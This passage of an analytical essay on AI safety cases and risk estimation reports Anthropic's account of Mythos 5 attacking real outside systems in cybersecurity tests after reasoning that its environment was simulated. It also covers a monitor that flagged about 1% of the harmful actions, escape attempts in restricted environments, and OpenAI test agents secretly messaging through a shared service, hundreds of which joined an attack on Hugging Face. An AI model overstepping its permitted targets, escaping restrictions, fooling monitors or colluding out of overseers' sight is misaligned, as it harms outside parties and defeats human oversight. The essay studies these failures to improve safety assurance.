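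For Mythos 5, Anthropic also varied the strength of a possible remedy, a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. If the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With one, two or three turns in between, the figures were 55%, 45% and 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This is close to the measured relation that a mechanism-based claim needs, but it covers only a few turns. For *k* turns, both of these curves come within five percentage points of every measurement that included a reminder:

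$$90\,(k+1)^{-0.6}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 38+52\times0.33^{k}$$

After 20 turns, the first predicts that the model would stop in about 14% of replays and the second predicts 38%. Each incident involved more than a thousand actions, so a developer couldn't rely on either.

All these experiments started after the model had already taken many actions in a run, and another AI model graded most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

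Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and found no single root cause. Milder forms occurred in training but didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic therefore identified conditions that made the failure more or less likely, but didn't fully explain why Mythos 5 was so prone to it.

### What capability scores could have revealed

Anthropic could have learned from capability scores that its models were able to break into real systems if something went wrong, which is a good reason to isolate a test. But the scores couldn't have shown whether a model would stop when the evidence suggested that its target was real.

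Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation where the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models it compared, so ranking them by capability would not have shown that Mythos 5 was the most dangerous in this situation.

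A second simulation used easy attacks to test willingness rather than skill. None of the released models attacked the outside company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit loopholes in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

Separate tests of the safeguards could have misled the developer too. After the event, Anthropic tried a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning and actions. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. The argument that the internet was simulated had affected both the model and its monitor. The monitor might have looked much more reliable in a test on models that didn't make such arguments.

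### Can interpretability supply mechanisms?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. It could help explain why two models with similar abilities behave differently, if researchers can connect particular internal processes to failures.

One obstacle has been that individual neurons, the computing units of a network, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites older work in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for neurons in GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or less than 2%.

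Recent work is more encouraging. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a model's computation with neurons about as compactly as with the artificial units researchers had invented to replace them. They used this description to trace which neurons contribute to an output.

The question isn't settled. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues instead that a neuron contributes to several features of a computation, in ways that depend on context. If so, an explanation that is correct in one conversation may be wrong in another.

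Even if researchers knew exactly what every neuron responds to, they would have only a list of the model's parts. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a public catalogue of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Such a catalogue might identify a neuron that responds to the idea of a simulation. To explain the incidents, researchers would also have to show how that neuron affects the decision to attack, what wrongly activates it, and how often.

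Anthropic's assessment of the incidents does link internal activity to a failure, but weakly. It used the translation method that Dubach describes. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the translation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the model's surrounding text did. A second tool showed that representations of words such as "probably" were slightly stronger when the model called its environment simulated than in comparable text.

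These results suggest that the model's written reasoning may have left out some doubt. But the translations can contain invented details, and Anthropic doesn't treat either result as decisive. Both tools also only read internal activity. A stronger experiment would amplify or suppress the internal signal and check whether the model attacked less or more often, as Anthropic did with the written evidence. Researchers would also need to know how often the same signal appears in environments that really are simulated.

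### A worked claim

Suppose a developer plans to run 100,000 cybersecurity tests next year and wants to estimate how often a model will harm a real outside system. This example covers one mechanism, in which the internet is open by mistake, the task has no permitted solution, and the model treats real systems as part of the exercise. A monitor can stop the run before an action takes effect.

| Step | Value | Measured or assumed? |
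|---|---|---|
| Tests in a year | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Internet open by mistake | 1 in 1,000 tests | Assumed |
| No permitted solution, given an open connection | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| Severely harmful action under those conditions | 33% | Measured for Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulation |
| Monitor misses the action | 5% | Assumed |
| Missed action harms an outside system | 50% | Assumed |

The expected number of harmful tests in a year is

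$$100{,}000\times0.001\times0.1\times0.33\times0.05\times0.5\approx0.08$$

or about one every 12 years. The multiplication doesn't assume independence, because each probability applies to cases in which the earlier steps have already happened.

That condition is hard to meet. The 5% might be far too low here if it came from a separate test of the monitor, because the model's reasoning could lead the monitor to treat the action as having no real consequences. If the monitor misses 90% of these actions, the estimate rises to about 1.5 harmful tests a year. With Mythos 5's measured rate of 82% and the original 5% miss rate, it would be about 0.2 a year.

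The one measured probability also has problems. Anthropic's figures come from 150 runs, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 26% to 41%. More importantly, an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rate. The environment was also simulated, as stated in the model's reasoning, so the model might behave differently on the real internet.

The developer could replace several assumptions with measurements. An automatic check could count how many test environments can reach the internet, and test designers could record which tasks have no permitted solution. The developer would also need to test the monitor on transcripts in which the model argues persuasively that its target is fake. The probability of harm to an outsider is harder to measure safely, so the developer could set it to 100% and accept an estimate twice as high.

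Anthropic's first search found six runs with serious incidents among about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, a rough overall frequency of 1 in 23,500. This isn't a rate for Mythos 5.1, because the search missed some relevant transcripts and covered different models. The simulation's 82% is about 19,000 times this frequency, but that ratio isn't an acceleration factor, because nearly all the ordinary tests may have lacked the conditions that the simulation deliberately combined.

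### How much can partial knowledge do?

Critics could object that AI has no settled laws like those for heat and metal fatigue. Electronics engineers argue about the exponent for solder, but they agree on the form of the equation. With AI, it may be unclear even whether repeated decisions are independent. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the point where it had recognized a real company and stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If the decisions were closely related, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is right.

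Mechanisms can also change whenever a developer retrains a model. In Anthropic's tests of whether models would try to escape from a restricted environment, the rate was 59% for Mythos 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. The changes don't follow a simple pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 27% in the simulated hacking task but 70% in the escape test. (In its text, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to escape, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.) Developers may therefore be able to use an old measurement to decide what to test in a new model, but not to predict the result.

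But retraining can also fix a mechanism. Anthropic had removed some exercises from Mythos 5's training that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, and it now considers the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more exercises of this kind scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

Unknown mechanisms are a more serious problem for any claim about total risk. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and also had no permitted solution. A calculation based only on known mechanisms would have effectively set this risk to zero. Field data can give a minimum estimate of what such an analysis missed. For example, if known mechanisms explain six of ten incidents, it missed at least the causes of the other four.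 Field data can't provide this estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

Attackers make the operating profile unstable because they can create a trigger on purpose. In the worked example, an open connection and an impossible task occur together in one test in 10,000. If an attacker can arrange both, each attempt has about a 0.8% chance of causing harm. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 56%. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements of reliability, while Pan and colleagues include hostile content among the stresses to test. Tests with hostile content can find weaknesses, but they can't predict how often somebody will exploit them.

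These objections count heavily against a precise figure for the risk of a whole AI system, but much less against using mechanisms to choose tests and fixes. In the example, making open connections ten times rarer would cut the estimated harm tenfold, whatever the true values of the other numbers, as long as the change didn't affect them. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would cut it by a factor of about 2.5. A working command for ending an impossible task might also help, since the internal research model used one in every replay soon after it lost its target. A developer can compare these options without knowing whether the total risk is one incident in 12 years or one in two years.

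## How can a safety case lead from component evidence to a claim about the whole system?

A safety case leads from component evidence to a system claim through a series of arguments, and each argument needs a reason why results for the parts are enough. The components here are mainly modules, such as a model, a code scanner or a robot's force limiter. A developer who can't give those reasons can test the whole system instead, but that takes an enormous number of tests if the harm is rare.

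### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case usually supports its top claim with smaller claims, such as "the agent can't change the robots' speed limits". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects evidence, or a set of smaller claims, to the claim above it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want nearly every step in a safety case to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. If the smaller claims aren't enough, the author has to add a side-claim that closes the gap and support that as well. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the case. Before the case is finished, the author must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk.

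Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish measurements from the conclusions people want to draw from them. "The agent attempted no sabotage in 3,000 test tasks" is a measurement, and "the agent won't sabotage our code" is a conclusion. Getting from one to the other requires a theory of why the tests are informative about real use. They think AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories.

### A draft case for a coding agent

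Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, drafted a safety case of this kind for their imaginary robotics firm. Its top claim is that three months of using the coding agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, at any time in the life of the robots that run the agent's code.

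Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance between the causes of harm. They assign 1 in 20,000 to harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 to the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 to scheming, in which the agent covertly works against the firm. These figures can be added even if the causes aren't independent, but only if every harmful scenario falls under one of them.

They developed only the scheming branch, which they split into harm through the robots' code and harm through the firm's other systems. The draft gives the robots' code the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems. They note that they haven't yet set the allocations at this step and that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target.

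The table shows the main steps for the robots' code in simplified form, with the premise that each step needs.

| Evidence about a component | Claim about the system | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on tests of stealth | The agent can't covertly sabotage the code | All sabotage requires stealth, and the firm's tools don't make the agent stealthier than the tested model |
| Every code change matches an approved request | No change is harmful | The requests themselves are safe and complete |
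| Each of several scanners catches most planted faults | Together they catch nearly all real faults | The scanners don't all miss the same faults, and the planted faults resemble what the agent would write |
| Reviewers find the faults in single changes | Harmful code doesn't reach the robots | No fault is spread over several changes that each look harmless |
| The robots' physical limits hold in tests | Faulty code can't injure anyone | The agent can't alter the limits, and every injury would require exceeding them |
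| The firm can shut the agent down quickly in a drill | The firm can remove bad code before it does harm | Somebody notices the problem in time |

None of the premises follows from the test next to it. For example, more tests of individual scanners wouldn't show whether they all miss the same faults.

The agent can also undermine the case by helping to produce the evidence. If it writes the tests for its own code, the firm needs to check those tests too. Barrett and colleagues therefore give no weight to anything the agent wrote unless somebody confirms it independently, and they don't count a scanner as independent if the agent helped build it.

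The draft lists 18 doubts about the safety case, 17 of them unresolved, and the firm has yet to gather most of the evidence on its new controls. The draft is therefore useful mainly as a list of what the firm would have to show.

### Guarding the AI part

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers should concentrate on building systems that use AI models safely and stop trying to make the models themselves trustworthy. They would treat the model as an untrusted part and check its behavior from outside while it runs. As a precedent, they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but doesn't certify software separately, because the hazards depend on where and how the software is used.

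A guard can be much simpler than the thing it guards. A program can limit a robot arm's force without modeling the code that moves the arm. Similarly, engineers can protect a nuclear reactor using a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed model of the core. The safety claim then depends mostly on the guard, which engineers can test thoroughly or even prove correct.

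But a simple guard only works against harms that somebody can specify exactly. A force limit is easy to specify, but a rule that recognizes every subtle fault in code that detects people is hard to write. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behavior is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents, and that the checker may itself need AI.

The developer then needs evidence about a second model, and the two may fail together. In Anthropic's experiments, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed nearly all of the model's harmful actions. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn against assuming that different designs fail independently. They want AI checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", but present this as a goal for research.

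A guard can also enforce the wrong requirement. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the failures behind modern aircraft accidents have come from the safety requirements themselves, never from failing to verify that a system met them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

I think their approach is the most convincing of the proposals when applied to physical limits and permissions, where a guard can be simple. It is much less useful for tasks in which recognizing harm takes as much judgment as doing the work.

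### Reusable templates

To make AI safety cases easier to write and compare, Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence into types and provide templates for assembling them. They also offer patterns for common problems, such as judging a system when there is no agreed correct answer. They apply the approach to a government system for evaluating tenders.

A template can remind an author what to include, and it helps reviewers find the same information in every safety case. But an author can complete the template without making a good argument. Suppose one section is for comparing the AI with the existing system, and the developer reports that the AI makes no more mistakes than the human panel it replaces. As Lee and colleagues point out, nobody may have certified the existing system, so an AI that is no worse might still be unsafe. The test might also have used easier tenders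 than the panel usually handles.

This is part of a wider criticism that good writing in a safety case can hide a weak inference. Barrett and colleagues call one version of this "pathological coherence", where a case fits together well only because its writers left out awkward facts or drew the boundary of the system so that the problem fell outside it.

Their own draft had such gaps, which checking the logic of its existing branches would not have revealed. They checked the draft for pathological coherence and found none. But when they compared it with British guidance on the risks from human insiders, they noticed that it didn't consider whether the agent might manipulate employees or help an outsider get into the firm's systems.

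Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. One of their remedies is a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. A counter-case seems more useful than another template, especially if the person writing it has no stake in the release and is allowed to examine evidence the developer left out.

### Evidence that software can combine

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes that software should do much of the work of combining component evidence. Each component gets a machine-readable record that contains a safety property, its measured value, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. A cryptographic fingerprint ties the record to the exact file tested. When developers join components, software combines the components' records and blocks the release if the combined record breaks a safety policy.

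In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 95%. Its developers add 2,000 documents with a score of 80%, and the software calculates a new score:

$$\frac{0.95\times8{,}000+0.80\times2{,}000}{10{,}000}=0.92$$

The records would be useful even without this calculation, because a developer could see exactly which version a test covered. The rules for combining them are the weak point, since Zhao chooses them without showing that they hold. The 92% is correct as an average over documents, but users don't ask about every document equally often. If 80% of their questions concern the new documents, the average over questions is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 83%.

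Another of the rules can overstate the robustness of a combined system. For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score and calls this conservative. But if the models never fail on the same input, both are right on only 40% of inputs. They disagree on the other 60%, and if the tie-break always picks the wrong answer, the pair's score is 0.4.

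An error like this could spread beyond one system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an architecture in which an assured system can become a component of a larger one, and they call for evidence that organizations can compare and reuse. Reuse would save a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in combining the original evidence would carry over to every larger system that uses the component.

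### Testing the whole system instead

A developer can avoid composition by testing the complete system and counting failures. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, we look for the value at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

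$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln0.05\approx-3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This rule of three works however the components are related, but the number of trials grows quickly as the harm gets rarer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time for 1,000 copies at one hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
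| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 340 years |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim. For the coding agent's top claim, each trial is three months of use. The firm would need 30,000 such periods without unacceptable harm, which would take one agent 7,500 years.

In the 1990s, Butler and Finelli made the same point about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They found that testing is more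 practical for systems that make decisions rarely in use but can be run quickly in tests. A system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. AI developers can save time in the same way if their simulations resemble real use closely enough.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

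$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For even odds of lasting a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. Someone who starts with more confidence needs less testing, but that initial confidence has to come from other evidence, such as results for components.

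The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to guarantee with AI agents. Lu and Bengio describe cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in which agents were supposed to work separately but discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Counting their runs as 1,200 independent trials would have been a serious mistake.

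### What composition can save

Component tests can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but only with an extra premise. Suppose harm occurs only when the agent attempts something dangerous and a guard misses it, and a developer wants to show that fewer than one task in a million ends in harm. Showing this by testing the whole system takes 3 million tasks without harm.

Testing the two parts seems to take only 6,000 trials. The developer needs 3,000 tasks in which the agent attempts nothing dangerous, and 3,000 dangerous attempts that the guard blocks. Each result supports a bound of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying them gives one in a million. (The guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to 90%, because either bound could be wrong.)

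An agent that makes fewer than one dangerous attempt per 1,000 tasks would need more than 3 million tasks to produce 3,000 attempts by itself, so the testers have to plant or provoke them. The 6,000 trials are enough only if the guard is at least as good at catching the agent's real attempts as the artificial ones, which the trials don't test.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has one of the largest records of direct measurement for any AI system. By its own analysis, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025. This result comes from the whole system's record on the road, so Waymo did not have to derive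 it from tests of the cameras, maps and software.

The evidence is thinner for rarer events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than expected for human drivers, a difference of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even if the cars had covered the whole distance without a death, the rule of three would only rule out death rates above one per 90 million miles. American drivers as a whole have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a record with no deaths would barely show an improvement.

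The result also depends on where the cars drove. Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix account for 89% of the miles. According to an earlier version of Waymo's data page, the company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. The cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million earlier miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than them in Austin. The Austin result may rest on few miles, but it shows how an average can hide a weakness in one place.

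In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept driving on city streets.

The incident is consistent with the 82% figure. Crash rates on surface streets are weak evidence about closed freeways, and crash counts don't include a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything. A safety case for Waymo should therefore make separate claims for surface streets and freeways, and use evidence such as near misses as well as crashes.

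### When evidence expires

Evidence stops supporting a claim when a change makes one of the premises behind it doubtful. Waymo accumulated its miles over years in which its software changed, so counting all of them as evidence for the current version assumes that the updates didn't make it worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault and make a program worse by any amount. They conclude that confidence in a fix has to come from running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix.

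For an AI agent, the retests depend on what changed.

| Change | Evidence now in doubt | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Capability and behavior tests, and the success rates of monitors on the old model's output | The model, the monitors on its output, and the whole system |
| New tool | Claims that the agent can't reach a harmful result | The tool together with the agent's existing tools and permissions |
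| Wider permission | Claims about containment and the size of possible losses | Actions that are newly possible, and whether anyone can stop or reverse them |
| New instructions or scaffold | Results that depended on the old setup | Typical tasks, long tasks and the relevant safety tests |
| New users or tasks | The failure rate measured in the old use | A sample of the new use, even if no software has changed |

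Some evidence remains valid after part of the system changes. A test of a robot's mechanical force limit still applies when the model is replaced, provided the new model can't alter that limit. But a new permission might let the model alter it, in which case the test may no longer apply even though the hardware hasn't changed.

Barrett and colleagues tie their claims about code oversight to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. After a change to any of these, the agent may only propose code until the new combination passes its tests. This sensibly limits what the agent can do while the evidence is weakest. However, Lee and colleagues note that companies often rely on models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice. Unless the supplier provides a fixed version or promises advance warning, the customer won't know when to retest.

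Xiaofei Zhao's software would reduce the work of retesting by rechecking only the records that depend on the changed component. That works if the developer has recorded every dependency. In the OpenAI tests, the agents created a connection between sessions meant to be separate, and a map of the intended design wouldn't have included it. A developer should therefore run some whole-system tests after every significant change, even if the map shows only one part as affected.

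The software also has to respond to the cause of a problem. In another part of the chatbot example, factual errors rise from 2% to 5%, probably because users have started asking about topics that the documents don't cover well. The software automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot, but that version would face the same new questions, so it might do no better.

### What laws and standards require

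The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. Companies that supply general-purpose models must give technical information to developers who build on those models. If a model poses systemic risks, its supplier must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. The Act requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't set a general failure rate, give a rule for combining component results, or require a safety case by that name. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements.

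Under the Act, suppliers of components for a high-risk system must generally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. A substantial modification to the system requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and included in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists further training and access to new tools among the changes that may require a developer to update its safety report.

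The robotics firm's coding agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, because it writes software and doesn't itself control the robots. The firm would still have to meet the safety rules for its machines.

Engineering standards are more specific about what a component supplier must provide. Barrett and colleagues give three examples. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires a safety manual for a compliant component. ISO 26262, for cars, requires the supplier of a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind to state its assumptions about how the component will be used. EN 50129, for railways, has conditions that the buyer must meet for the safety claim to hold. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply similar documents with their models.

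*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) reports that assessing a component without knowing its use is difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle, or a mixture, and analyzing all the possibilities is harder than analyzing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

IEC 61508's least demanding level for a safety function that operates continuously is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. The most demanding level is fewer than one per 100 million hours, which takes 300 million failure-free hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at this level, although it also states that extremely high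 reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The standard's table of failure-free hours is only informative, so suppliers don't have to follow it.
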